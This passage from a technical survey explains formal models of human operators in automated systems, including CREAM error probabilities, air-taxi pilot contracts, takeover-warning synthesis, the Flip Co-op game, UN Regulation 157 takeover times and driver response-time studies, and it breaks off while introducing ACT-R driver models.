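A limit of one slip treats common and rare slips alike, so it does not help an engineer decide what to fix first. Bolton, Zheng and Kang (2021), in *A formal method for including the probability of erroneous human task behavior*, address this with CREAM, a human reliability analysis method for estimating how often people make errors.

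An analyst using CREAM first rates whether each of nine working conditions, such as the time available, the time of day and the number of simultaneous goals, helps performance, harms it or makes no difference. The analyst then decides whether a step mainly involves observing, interpreting, planning or executing, and which failure is most likely, such as overlooking a signal or skipping an action. Each kind of failure has a basic probability, derived from a database of human performance, which the analyst adjusts for the working conditions.

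With these probabilities in the task model, a probabilistic model checker can calculate how likely an outcome is. For larger models, a statistical model checker can simulate many runs and estimate the likelihood with a confidence interval. Bolton and colleagues demonstrate their approach on a cash machine. An earlier study, which Bolton describes in *Novel Developments in Formal Methods for Human Factors Engineering*, combined CREAM with probabilistic model checking to study medicine dispensing in a pharmacy.

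Some invented numbers for the repaired radiation machine show how a probability adds to a limit. Suppose a treatment takes three keystrokes and the technician gets each one wrong with probability 0.01, independently. Ignoring the extra keystrokes needed to recover from a mistake, the probability of two or more mistakes is

$3 \times 0.01^2 \times 0.99 + 0.01^3 \approx 0.0003$

The proof rules out failure from a single mistake, so the machine should fail in at most about 3 treatments in 10,000. If a night shift doubles the error rate to 0.02, that bound roughly quadruples, to about 12 in 10,000. The result is therefore sensitive to error rates, which are the hardest numbers to obtain.

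CREAM's probabilities are not very reliable. They depend on experts' subjective ratings, so a probability calculated to four decimal places may rest on a rating of "time of day" as harmful or neutral. Bolton and colleagues cite a finding that the method's three versions had large error ranges and gave inconsistent predictions, which led other researchers to produce a revised version. Bolton and colleagues also consider CREAM well validated because it has been used successfully in nuclear plants, hospitals and elsewhere. That is some reassurance, but comparing its predictions with error counts from the same workplace would be a better test.

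### The air-taxi pilot as a contract

A model can also leave out the procedure and specify only what the supervisor must deliver. *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* (Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues, 2021) does this for an air taxi with a human pilot and a software copilot. In one scenario, tall buildings interfere with the GPS signal. The copilot detects that the GPS position conflicts with two other sensors and alerts the pilot, who agrees or disagrees that GPS is unreliable and has the final say.

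Each member of the team has a contract, a list of guarantees about its behaviour. One of the pilot's central guarantees is to answer "agree" or "disagree" one time step after the copilot reports an unreliable sensor, and at no other time. The contract does not specify which answer is right. The copilot guarantees that it changes the active sensor only if the pilot agrees and another reliable sensor is available. A program proves that the team has certain properties if both members keep their contracts.

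Bhattacharyya and colleagues proved nine properties. One is that the pilot responds to alerts, which repeats the pilot's contract. A more informative one is that an unreliable sensor remains in use only if the pilot disagreed with the copilot, the sensor has just become unreliable, or there was no reliable alternative. This holds even if the pilot has bad judgement, because a wrong "disagree" still satisfies the first condition.

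It does not hold for a pilot who says nothing. If GPS has been unreliable for a while, another sensor is working and the pilot has not answered, the copilot's contract keeps GPS active, and none of the three explanations applies. Bhattacharyya and colleagues inject errors into the GPS readings in their simulator but no faults into the pilot, and they leave a pilot who is too busy to respond or responds late to future work. That is a large omission for a supervisor model, because failing to respond is one of the most obvious things a busy pilot might do.

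The contract does have advantages. It covers every procedure that produces an answer on time, so the proof still holds if training changes. It is also short enough to test in a simulator by recording whether pilots answer. Designers can sometimes enforce part of it, too. Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest greying out the "abort landing" button outside the landing phase, so that the pilot cannot break the guarantee about when to use it.

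Formal verification and simulation together uncovered nine errors, five of them in the copilot's design. In one, the copilot missed the pilot's answer about a sensor. In another, it recommended a new sensor without checking that the sensor was reliable. The pilot's contract, though only a few lines long, also contained an error that made the pilot select a landing site one time step too late.

### Modelling why people err

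Neither the contract nor the mistake generator explains why a person would fail. The generator allows the technician to press X instead of E, but gives no reason why they would press X rather than any other wrong key. CREAM supplies general causes, such as time pressure, but doesn't simulate what the person knows or remembers.

Bolton and Bass's *Generating Erroneous Human Behavior from Strategic Knowledge in Task Models* comes closer to modelling the causes of mistakes, because it generates the mistakes from the conditions in the task tree. For instance, a driver might misapply the condition for driving at the desired speed and keep going although the light ahead is red. The model then identifies what the driver failed to take into account, but it does not explain why.

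*Programmable user models* describe a person's goals, their beliefs about the machine, the information on its displays and the actions available. The model selects actions that should achieve the goals according to those beliefs, so some mistakes follow from the person's reasoning without anyone adding them. Ann Blandford, Paul Curzon and their colleagues built such models into formal proofs. In work that Bolton and colleagues describe, the models produced omitted, repeated and badly ordered actions. They also produced *post-completion errors*, in which someone achieves their main goal and forgets the remaining steps. With a vending machine, that could mean taking the chocolate and leaving the change. Unlike a generator that merely omits an action, the model shows why the change is forgotten, which suggests designing the machine to return it first.

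A model of this kind could include the driver's belief that cruise control is on, and allow the driver to forget this while dealing with the merging car. The modeler would then not have to choose between a driver who never remembers and one who never forgets. The model would also give researchers a reason to test whether real drivers forget when distracted.

The main objection to cognitive models is that they can produce only the mistakes their mechanisms allow. Researchers have added the effects of mental workload, conspicuous signals, habit and impatience, but a proof does not cover behaviour caused by mechanisms they left out. The mistake generator needs no theory of the mind, so within its limit it can find slips that no theory predicted. That breadth is valuable in a safety proof, but a cognitive model is more useful for deciding what to change once the proof has failed.

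## Car following with handover: the driver as a response time

Task models and cognitive models both need a lot of detail about the person. A much cruder model of the supervisor is a single number, T, which is how many time steps a driver needs to take over. *Synthesis for Human-in-the-Loop Control Systems* (Li, Sadigh and colleagues, 2014) uses T to construct a car controller that warns the driver early enough. In the invented Level 3 example, the end of the car's stretch of motorway was known 20 seconds ahead, so timing the takeover request was easy. In traffic, the danger depends on what other drivers do next, so the synthesis program has to work out which of their moves should trigger a warning.

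### How car A loses car B

Car A, the automated one, is following car B while a third car, C, comes up from behind. The road has two lanes and ten squares, and all three cars are travelling to the right:

| Even lane | 2 | 4 (car A) | 6 (car B) | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd lane | 1 (car C) | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |

In one time step, A and C can move up to two squares ahead and B can move one. A car that moves one square ahead can change lanes in the same step, so B can go from 6 to either 7 or 8. Car A's sensors cover two squares ahead in both lanes, but only one if another car is directly in front. A must keep B in view at every step without hitting anything. Li's dissertation, *Specification Mining* (2013), gives the fullest account of these rules.

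The task can fail in two steps:

| Step | Car B | Car C | Car A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | On 6 | On 1 | On 4, with B in view |
| 1 | Moves to 8 | Moves to 5 | Moves to 6, with B in view |
| 2 | Moves to 10 | Moves to 8 | Stays on 6, with C in front and B out of view |

Car A has no better move in step 2. C has taken the square ahead, and a rule forbids two side-by-side cars from swapping lanes at the same time, so A cannot go to 7 while C is crossing to 8. In step 1, A could only have stayed on 4 instead. Li and colleagues count that position as lost too, although under the published rules A could apparently cross to 5 behind C and see B from there.

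C's driver can make the task fail by overtaking and cutting into the gap, even without malice. No controller for car A can prevent this, so none can guarantee the task without help.

### Three components and four criteria

Li and colleagues' complete controller has three components: an *automatic controller*, an *advisory controller* and the driver. The automatic controller drives the car. The advisory controller monitors the traffic and sends a signal called auto, which is true while the automatic controller can handle the traffic and becomes false when the driver should take over. The driver can take control at any moment by pressing a pedal or a button, and the driver's commands then replace the automatic controller's. If the driver ignores the signal, the automatic controller keeps driving. Li and colleagues reject the opposite arrangement, in which the car can overrule the driver, because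 engineers can rarely model the environment completely.

The paper derives four criteria from a 2013 description of Level 3 automation by NHTSA, the US road safety agency. NHTSA expects the driver to be available for occasional control after a comfortable transition time. Let F(q) mean that the state q is unsafe.

- *Monitoring*: whether auto is true depends only on what has happened so far, up to and including the other cars' latest move, and not on predictions.
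- *Minimally intervening*: the warnings minimise a cost that combines the probability that the other cars will force a failure with the burden of having a person drive.
- *Prescient*: when auto becomes false, every unsafe state is at least T transitions away.
- *Conditionally correct*: while auto is true, the present state is safe. If auto becomes false in state q, the car also stays safe for another T − 1 transitions.

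If $R_T(q)$ is the set of states that the car can reach from q in at most T − 1 transitions, the second half of the last criterion is

$\neg F(q') \quad \text{for every } q' \in R_T(q)$

This nearly repeats the prescience criterion, since if the nearest unsafe state is T transitions away, the first T − 1 must be safe.

To choose T, an engineer has to convert seconds into steps. Li and colleagues cite driver reaction times of 1 to 2.5 seconds but don't say how long a step lasts. With half-second steps, the slowest of these drivers would need T = 5. These times may be too short for a handover, because they come from research on reactions to events on the road, and a driver who has been watching a video must first work out what is going on. The usual measure of takeover time may also underestimate how long a driver needs. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a systematic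 review, defines it as the interval between the takeover request and the driver's first conscious input, but a driver can touch the wheel before understanding the traffic. Li and colleagues want T to include time to study the situation, which makes it harder to measure. Real takeover times also vary a good deal, but T is the same at every warning.

### Turning a lost game into a warning

The assumptions in the specification describe how B and C may move, and the guarantees include A's task and the rules for its movements. In the synthesis game, A plays against the other cars. If A has a winning strategy, it needs no driver. Otherwise, the other cars have a *counterstrategy*, a plan that defeats A whatever it does.

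The program writes this plan as a *counterstrategy graph*. Each node is a position in the game, plus any memory the plan needs. Each edge is a move the plan specifies for the other cars, followed by one of A's legal replies.

Next, the program marks two kinds of *failure-prone* nodes. At a *failure-imminent* node, the other cars can make a move to which A has no legal reply. The position after step 1 is failure-imminent because A can still see B, but C is about to cut in. A *failure-doomed* node belongs to a loop in which A never breaks a rule but also never achieves something it is supposed to achieve. In another of Li's examples, car A has to get through a hallway to reach a goal on the far side, and car B can block it forever by mirroring its movements. The program shrinks each loop to a single node, which leaves a graph without cycles.

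An engineer can remove an edge from the graph by assuming that the other cars will not make that move in that position. In temporal logic, the assumption is

$\mathrm{G}\,(a \to \neg\,\mathrm{X}\,b)$

where X stands for "at the next step". It means that whenever the position is a, the other cars' next move is not b. With enough of these assumptions, no route leads from the start to a failure-prone node. Let φ be all of them together. If φ makes the game winnable, the program can synthesise an automatic controller that is correct as long as φ holds. The advisory controller is then very simple, because it only has to check whether the other cars have just broken φ and, if they have, set auto to false.

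So φ is both the condition under which the car can drive itself and the trigger for the warning. Bloem and colleagues criticise many ways of handling assumptions, but they like the idea of comparing the environment's actual behaviour with a counterstrategy. The worst case may rarely occur, and the driver gets no warning while the other cars behave reasonably.

There are usually many ways to cut the graph. To leave the driver enough time, the program cuts only edges that begin at least T steps from a failure-prone node. Among these, it looks for the set with the lowest total weight, which is a standard *minimum cut* problem with fast algorithms. The weight of an edge from node q to node r is

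$w(q, r) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } r \text{ is failure-prone} \\ \dfrac{\text{pen}(q) \times \text{len}(q)}{c(q)} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$

Here len(q) is the number of steps from q to the nearest failure-prone node, so early warnings are penalized more heavily because the person has to drive for longer. The term c(q) is the number of legal moves open to the other cars. Li and colleagues assume that the other cars choose among these at random, so each move is less likely when there are more of them. The designer sets the penalty, pen(q), low enough to keep the weight below 1, so that a last-moment warning is penalized most heavily.

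### How T moves the warning

For the car-following example with T = 1, the program returns a φ with three forbidden moves, all from the starting position:

- B moves to 8 and C moves to 5.
- B stays on 6 and C moves to 3.
- B stays on 6 and C moves to 5.

The first move is step 1 of the failure above. The warning comes as B and C make that move, one step before A loses sight of B. The other two moves leave B visible directly in front of A, and the driver would notice only a car coming up in the next lane. These moves trigger a warning because the counterstrategy can still win from there in more steps.

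Under Li's rules, B and C each have three possible first moves. C is limited to three because it may not drive into A's square. Three of the nine combinations break φ, so if B and C chose at random, the driver would get a warning in the first step a third of the time.

If the driver needs two steps to respond (T = 2), the car cannot safely start out driving itself. The starting position is one step from a failure-prone node, so even a warning at the start would come too late. Li and colleagues' algorithm assumes there is always enough time for a warning, and Li's dissertation adds that if there isn't, the person should take control immediately.

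A longer road shows the effect of T more gradually. Suppose C starts further back, so that the other cars need three bad moves in a row to reach a failure-prone node. At each point they have two legal moves, one that continues the counterstrategy and one that ends the danger. With a penalty of 0.1, the possible warnings are:

| Warn at | Weight | Allowed if | Chance of a warning | Chance that the danger continues after the warning |
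|---|---|---|---|---|
| First bad move | 0.1 × 3 / 2 = 0.15 | T is 3 or less | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Second bad move | 0.1 × 2 / 2 = 0.10 | T is 2 or less | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Third bad move | 1 | T is 1 | 1/8 | 1 |

If T is 1 or 2, the least disruptive choice is to warn at the second bad move. If T is 3, only a warning at the first bad move is early enough, and if T is 4, the driver has to drive from the start. Going from T = 2 to T = 3 doubles the number of warnings and raises the share that turn out to be unnecessary from half to three quarters. Sadigh (2017), in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, describes the same trade-off in general terms, noting that cutting edges near the start is more conservative than cutting them near the failure.

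The table also shows that the "minimally intervening" option is not always the one with the fewest warnings. For T = 1, the program could halve the number of warnings by waiting for the third bad move, but the weights make that the worst option. This is probably sensible, since most drivers would rather be warned earlier, but whether the optimum is a good choice depends on the formula for the weights.

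Unnecessary warnings could also make the driver slower to respond. Someone who has taken over three times for nothing may take longer the fourth time. A fixed T cannot represent this change, so the program would keep timing its warnings for the original response time.

### What happens after the warning

Li and colleagues prove that their algorithm produces either a fully autonomous controller or one that meets all four criteria for the chosen T. The theorem assumes that every failure-prone node is at least T steps from the start and that the counterstrategy forces a failure as quickly as possible. Without the second assumption, the other cars might be able to force a failure sooner, and the warning could come too late.

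For the car and driver together, the guarantee covers the time up to the warning and the T − 1 transitions after it, so with T = 1 it ends at the warning. A driver who takes over within that time receives a car in a safe state. The controller has no fallback manoeuvre, so if the driver needs more than T steps, the controller keeps driving in a situation it is not guaranteed to handle.

The theorem places no requirement on how the driver drives. Li and colleagues represent the driver as a machine with the same inputs and outputs as the automatic controller, but add that the driver could be any relation between those inputs and outputs. A driver who brakes gently and one who swerves into car C both fit this description. Li and colleagues leave more realistic drivers to future work, and three years later Sadigh still listed guarantees that incorporate operator models as planned work.

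The game also gives no reason to expect the driver to do better. A counterstrategy defeats every sequence of moves that car A can make, whether a program or a person chooses them. If B and C carry on as in the example, a driver limited to A's moves and A's view will lose B as well. A real driver helps only if they have something the model leaves out, such as better eyesight than the sensors or the option of sounding the horn, or if the other drivers stop getting in the way. This is often realistic, and Li and colleagues mention limited sensor range as one reason why full automation may be impossible. Even so, the case for handing over rests on abilities that the proof leaves out.

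The automatic controller's behaviour is also not guaranteed during the T − 1 transitions after the warning, because its guarantees are conditional on φ and the warning comes exactly when φ fails. Bloem and colleagues give the example of a system that must answer two kinds of request, assuming the two never arrive together. If they do even once, a correctly synthesised system may ignore all later requests. The proof of the four criteria measures distances in a graph that contains only legal moves by car A, so it holds only if the automatic controller keeps making legal moves after φ has failed. Li and colleagues don't state this condition, though an engineer could easily add it.

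T also matters when the driver wants to hand control back. Li's dissertation suggests that the car should watch the traffic until it reaches a state from which the automatic controller can win whatever the other cars do for the next T steps. It should then tell the driver it is ready. Otherwise, the car might take control and need the driver again before the driver could respond.

### Flip Co-op: control as a move in a game

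A handover is worthwhile only if the person will do better than the automation by enough to justify the switch. *Flip Co-op* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2025) makes this comparison explicit. In its model, the system's state includes who has control, and at each step the human and the automation each decide whether to act or stay idle.

The rules favour the human. While the human is driving, the automation gets control only if both act. While the automation is driving, it keeps control if the human stays idle. The human takes over for certain if both act, and with probability p if only the human acts.

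Both players want to minimise the same total cost, which includes the cost of driving and the cost of each attempt to transfer control. Let Δ be the expected future cost with the automation driving minus the expected future cost with the human driving. If acting costs the human h and the automation a, the options while the automation is driving compare as follows:

| Who acts | Expected cost compared with doing nothing |
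|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 |
| Human only | h − pΔ |
| Both | h + a − Δ |

The human should therefore act alone, rather than do nothing, when Δ is at least h/p. The automation should act too when Δ is more than a/(1 − p). In one of Banik and Hovakimyan's examples, h is 0.35 and a is 0.2, up to a scale factor. If p is 0.7 and Δ is 0.6, the human acting alone lowers the cost by 0.07 compared with doing nothing, and both acting lowers it by 0.05, so the human should act alone. If p falls to 0.4, the human acting alone raises the cost by 0.11, so the automation should act too.

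The published rule mistakenly omits a comparison between joint action and doing nothing. Under it, both players act whenever Δ is above a/(1 − p), unless the human should act alone. For p = 0.4 this threshold is about 0.33, so the rule prescribes a handover at Δ = 0.4, although by the costs in the table this is 0.15 worse than leaving the automation in control. Joint action should also require Δ to be more than h + a, which is 0.55 here.

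Banik and Hovakimyan apply the method to a simulated vehicle on a straight road, a left-hand bend and another straight. They assume that p rises from 0.1 to 0.8 as the vehicle approaches the bend and falls afterwards. In one scenario the automation drives for much of the route, including the bend, and in another the human drives almost throughout. The simulation shows how the chosen costs and probabilities determine who drives. No human drivers took part, so it doesn't show whether real drivers would follow the strategy.

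The results depend on two explicit assumptions: the system knows p, and the human has the same costs as the automation. Banik and Hovakimyan concede that nobody can measure p directly and that it may change with time and circumstances. They also suspect that p falls below 1 because the two players' aims differ, so their second version of the game sets p to 1 and gives each player its own costs. But while the human is driving, the method works only if both players agree on how much better or worse it would be for the automation to drive. This excludes a driver who overestimates their own driving and refuses to hand over, which is one of the disagreements an engineer would most want to study.

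The meaning of p has since changed. Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Flip-Team*, define it as the probability that an attempted override succeeds, given delays in the interface and the way the system settles conflicting commands. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, from the same year, defines p as the human's propensity to override, which may depend on trust, workload and the importance of the task. The equations are the same, but while a technician could measure the first p by pressing the override button a few hundred times, measuring the second requires watching operators at work, which the second paper leaves to future research.

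Both papers describe a cooperative game. *Flip-Team* notes that because the players share one cost, the problem is equivalent to a multi-agent Markov decision process. In other work, the automation plays against a driver model learned from simulated behaviour, so the modelled driver can do things that don't help.

Flip Co-op has no equivalent of T, since a successful takeover takes effect at the next step, but failed attempts can still delay control. If p is 0.4 and each attempt is independent, a human acting alone needs 2.5 attempts on average and has about an 8 per cent chance of not being in control after five. In Li and colleagues' model with T = 5, that chance would be zero.

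## Automated lane keeping: response times written into regulation

Li and colleagues let engineers choose T, the driver's response time. Lawmakers have set some of the times for cars that keep their lane automatically on motorways. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) lists what a manufacturer must demonstrate to get an *automated lane keeping system* approved. Such a system steers and controls speed for long periods without driver input, which makes it a Level 3 system. It may operate only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The original version, in force since January 2021, limited it to 60 km/h. Amendments in force since January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h, but above 60 km/h the car must be able to change lanes during a fallback manoeuvre.

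The regulation gives the person in the seat at least 10 seconds to respond to a takeover request in most situations. It also includes a simulated driver that is already driving and starts to brake about a second after another car cuts in. Approval authorities can use this simulated driver to decide which collisions the automated system should be able to avoid.

### From takeover request to fallback manoeuvre

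The regulation calls the fallback a "minimum risk manoeuvre". The usual sequence after a takeover request is:

| Time since the request | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 0 s | Shows a visual signal with a sound or vibration, and stops any film or game on its built-in displays |
| 4 s at the latest | Escalates the warning and adds a signal that the driver can feel |
| 10 s at the earliest | Starts the fallback manoeuvre if the driver has not taken over |
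| During the fallback | Switches on the hazard lights and brakes, normally at no more than 4 m/s², until it stops or the driver takes over |

The system keeps driving while it waits. It may slow down, but it must not stop unless the situation requires it. After a severe failure of the car or the system, the fallback can start immediately.

The 10 seconds are the minimum time the machine must wait, not a deadline for the driver. For a planned event, such as a motorway exit, the car must issue the request early enough for the fallback to stop it before the exit if the driver never responds. At 130 km/h, the car travels 361 metres in 10 seconds and needs another 163 metres to stop at 4 m/s². Unless it slows down first, it must therefore issue the request at least 524 metres, or 19 seconds, before the exit. As with the fallback in the 8-second car, this guarantee holds even if the driver ignores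 the request.

For unplanned events, such as roadworks or a load falling from a lorry, the system must issue the request as soon as it detects the event, however little time that leaves. The driver is not responsible for avoiding an immediate collision. If gentle braking would not be enough, the system performs an emergency manoeuvre, and it may delay handing over control until the danger has passed.

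Drivers can take over by using the off switch, or by steering, braking or accelerating with a hand on the wheel. After a request to take over, they can also just take hold of the wheel, if the system confirms they are attentive. Drivers count as attentive if they are looking mainly at the road ahead or at the mirrors.

### Checking that a driver is available

The car must issue a takeover request if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the seat belt. It must also monitor whether the driver is able to respond. Signs suggested in the regulation include blinking, deliberate head movements and use of the controls. The car must treat the driver as unavailable and give a warning unless at least two signs have each indicated within the last 30 seconds that the driver is available. If the warning goes on for 15 seconds without an appropriate response, the car must issue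 a takeover request.

These limits allow a long delay. Suppose a driver loses consciousness just after passing both checks, and the system uses all the time it is allowed. The warning starts after 30 seconds, the takeover request after 45 and the fallback after 55 at the earliest. At 130 km/h, the car will have travelled almost 2 kilometres by then. A system that detects the driver's closed eyes can act much sooner, since the regulation lets it treat the driver as unavailable at any time.

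The checks say little about whether the driver understands the traffic. Someone absorbed in a film still blinks and moves their head.

### How long drivers take

In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint reviewed 100 articles on takeovers. One was a meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues of 520 takeover cases, in which mean takeover times averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

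Traffic and distraction explain some of the variation. In one study, young drivers with no other task averaged 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 in heavy traffic. In another, older drivers who had been reading averaged 4.33 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.84.

These means are well under 10 seconds, but whether the 10-second rule gives drivers enough time depends on how many are much slower than average. Liang and colleagues report that takeover times are typically right-skewed, with a long tail of slow responses. For the older readers, a normal distribution would put about 1 response in 1,000 above 10 seconds. A lognormal distribution, which is right-skewed, would put about 12 in 1,000 above 10 seconds with the same mean and standard deviation. The mean and standard deviation alone don't rule out a share as high as 95 in 1,000.

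In a study that gave drivers 10 seconds to take over, they took between 1.4 and 6.7 seconds. That is encouraging, but a small study could easily miss a problem that affects 1 response in 100.

Data from real cars show faster responses. Favarò and colleagues collected 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, whose mean times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Liang and colleagues calculate an overall mean of 1.14 seconds, less than half the average in the meta-analysis. Manufacturers' test drivers are paid to watch the road, while a Level 3 driver may be watching a film, so the difference does not necessarily mean that ordinary drivers respond faster on the road than in a simulator.

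Response times also depend on the *time budget*, the time between the takeover request and the point where the system can no longer continue. In one experiment, mean takeover time rose from 2.07 seconds with a 3-second budget to 3.47 seconds with an 11-second budget, then fell to 3.08 seconds with a 15-second budget. A value of T measured with a short budget may therefore be too low for a car that gives drivers more time.

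### Touching the controls and driving well

Takeover time ends at the driver's first conscious input, which researchers usually identify as a steering wheel turn of more than 2 degrees or a brake pedal movement of more than 10 per cent. Regaining proper control can take far longer. *DeepTake* (Pakdamanian, Sheng and colleagues, 2021) cites studies with results ranging from a mean of 0.87 seconds for braking to 40 seconds for stabilising the vehicle. It also cites a finding that takeover time and quality appear to be independent.

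*Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (Feng, 2026) divides readiness into four parts that develop at different rates: watching the road, understanding what is happening on it, deciding to step in, and being able to drive. In Feng's example, a driver pauses a film, glances at some roadworks and tells the car, "I'm ready." The driver may have understood the situation or may just be complying with a request.

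Researchers disagree about how to measure takeover quality. Liang and colleagues found 38 indicators, some of which conflict. For example, braking abruptly can keep the car further from a collision, but it makes the takeover less comfortable and may reduce trust in the automation.

The studies in the review recommend time budgets of 5 to 15 seconds. On average, the takeover takes 2.65 seconds, which leaves 6 seconds. Many experiments use a 7-second budget, although one found that this left drivers with low awareness of the situation. The regulation's 10 seconds are within the recommended range, and drivers have slightly more time than the comparison suggests, because at 10 seconds the car starts its fallback instead of giving up control. But the regulation lets a driver take over by holding the wheel and looking ahead, which is much closer to touching the controls than to driving well.

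### When 10 seconds is not enough

Even if 12 responses in 1,000 take longer than 10 seconds, the weaker property from the 8-second car can still hold every time: either the driver is in control or the fallback has started. Calinescu, Alasmari and Gleirscher (2021) rely on this kind of argument in *Maintaining driver attentiveness in shared-control autonomous driving*. Their method uses a program that predicts takeover times with 93 per cent accuracy, which they consider sufficient because the lane keeping system can ensure safety at all times, if necessary by performing the fallback.

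This works well for slow drivers, but it has a drawback. At 12 slow responses per 1,000, someone who receives 100 takeover requests a year would trigger about one fallback a year. Calinescu and colleagues, writing about the original 60 km/h version, regard the manoeuvre as a last resort because it can involve stopping in a motorway lane. A faster system must be able to change lanes and look for a safer place to stop, but it may not find one on a crowded motorway with no hard shoulder. Braking from 130 km/h takes about 9 seconds, so some slow drivers will take over before the car stops.

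Waiting longer could reduce the number of fallbacks, and the regulation allows this because 10 seconds is only a minimum. However, Liang and colleagues warn that drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm. They propose predicting each driver's takeover time and adding a buffer, but this requires a reliable prediction before the system issues the request.

The fallback offers much less protection against a driver who responds promptly but drives badly. Suppose a driver grabs the wheel after 3 seconds and looks ahead but has not noticed a car in the next lane. The system can hand over control without ever starting the fallback. After the handover, automatic emergency braking must remain available, but the car must not switch automatically to another system that continuously steers or controls speed.

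The fallback removes the need to assume that every driver responds within a certain time. Safety after the handover still depends on a stronger assumption, that a driver who passes the regulation's checks is ready to drive. A severe failure also weakens the guarantee, because the system may then be unable to perform the fallback properly.

### The competent and careful driver

The other driver in the regulation is a benchmark for the automated system. The system must not cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". In situations without a specific rule, it must perform at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver". The regulation offers two simulated versions of this driver as guidance and applies them to three situations: another car cuts in, the car ahead leaves the lane and exposes an obstacle, or the car ahead brakes suddenly. A collision counts as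 preventable if the simulated driver avoids it.

In the first version, the driver can only brake. In a cut-in, the response time starts when the other car's centre is more than 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane, the assumed limit of normal wandering. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. Braking then builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s². The cut-in counts as dangerous only if the cars would collide in less than 2 seconds at their present speeds.

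Suppose the automated car is travelling at 60 km/h and the other car cuts in at a steady 40 km/h. The gap closes at 5.56 metres per second until the driver brakes:

| Stage | Duration | Reduction in the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising the risk | 0.40 s | 2.2 m |
| Delay before braking | 0.75 s | 4.2 m |
| Braking builds up | 0.60 s | 2.9 m |
| Full braking until the speeds match | 0.43 s | 0.7 m |
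| Total | 2.18 s | 10.0 m |

The collision is therefore preventable if the gap is more than 10 metres when timing starts. With a 9-metre gap, the simulated driver hits the other car at a relative speed of about 14 km/h.

The second version anticipates danger and brakes in proportion to it. In a cut-in, it can react as soon as the other car starts moving sideways on a collision course, and its only delay is 0.75 seconds. In the same 9-metre case, this driver starts braking about 0.8 seconds earlier than the first, assuming that the lanes are 3.5 metres wide, both cars are 1.8 metres wide and start in the middle of their lanes, and the other car moves sideways at 1 metre per second. Even at its "comfortable" braking rate of 4 m/s², it avoids the collision with about 2 metres to spare, so the collision counts as preventable under this benchmark but not under the first.

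In this case, a specific rule for cut-ins settles the question. It applies if the other car's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds before its front tyre is 0.3 metres over the lane marking. At that point, the system must be able to avoid a collision if the time to collision satisfies

$\text{TTC} > \dfrac{v_{\text{rel}}}{2 \times 6\ \text{m/s}^2} + 0.35\ \text{s}$

where $v_{\text{rel}}$ is the difference in speed. Here the threshold is 0.81 seconds and the 9-metre case leaves 0.84, so the machine must avoid a collision that the first simulated driver would not. The formula describes a machine that reacts in 0.35 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s². The regulation acknowledges that machines may be able to prevent some collisions that its simulated humans cannot.

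### The rules in late 2026

The amended regulation with the 130 km/h limit is still in force, along with later supplements. A United Nations register lists 57 parties to the regulation, as well as amendments notified as recently as January 2026. Another supplement is due for a vote in March 2027. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026), that supplement covers safety management and consultation between approval authorities, not takeover times.

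UN Regulation 171 covers Level 2 systems, whose drivers must supervise all the time. EUR-Lex, the European Union's legal database, lists it as in force since September 2024. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global rules for more general automated driving systems, including a draft regulation provisionally numbered 185. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July, and it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months.

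Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that the new rules keep the competent and careful human driver as the minimum standard, so this benchmark may soon apply to many more vehicles.

### Testing the benchmark against real drivers

A competent and careful driver need not be an average one, so evidence that most people brake later than the model would not refute it. But the standard should describe what competent, careful drivers actually do. The two versions cannot both be right about when such a driver starts to brake in the 9-metre case. Recordings of good drivers in similar cut-ins could show which is closer.

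*Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) runs the regulation's driver models on situations from real traffic and on simplified versions described by a few parameters. This tests how well the simplified situations represent real traffic, but not whether people brake as the models do. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) explains that a benchmark driver is appealing because it is difficult to prove that an automated vehicle meets a target accident rate in every setting where it operates.

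*A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (2021) shows why driver models should be compared directly with human driving. It tested a different model using recordings of 3,279 lane changes on fairly busy motorways. After training on each lane change, the model was run in the same conditions, and in 41.7 per cent of cases it crashed or left the road. In the rest, it kept unrealistic safety margins. A similar test could check whether the regulation's models brake when careful drivers do and leave gaps that those drivers would accept, though these results do not show that the regulation's models are wrong.

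## Lane changes: drivers with probabilities, from cognitive theory and from recordings

The simulated drivers in the UN regulation react the same way every time, but real drivers vary. One pulls out early behind a slow lorry, another waits until the last moment, and the same person may do either on different days. A Markov model can represent this variation, using probabilities that some researchers have derived from a psychological theory of driving and others from recordings of people at the wheel. In both cases, unlike in a Level 3 car, the person drives and the machine advises, corrects or predicts, but the results are still conditional guarantees.

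### ACT-R at the wheel

ACT-R (Adaptive Control of Thought–Rational) is a cognitive architecture, a general computer model of perception, memory and action. John R. Anderson first presented it in 1983. One of its two layers handles seeing and moving. The other contains declarative memory for facts and goals, such as the speed limit, and procedural memory for rules, such as "if the car ahead is slow, try to overtake". It also models human limits, so memories fade and movements take time.

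Salvucci (2006), in *Modeling Driver Behavior*, used ACT-R to build a driver for a multi-lane highway. The driver repeats three steps:

- *Control*: the driver steers by watching a near point, 10 metres ahead in the lane, and a far point further up the road, and adjusts the car's speed to the car ahead.
- *Monitoring*: now and then the driver looks at one of four areas (either lane, ahead or behind) and remembers any car there.
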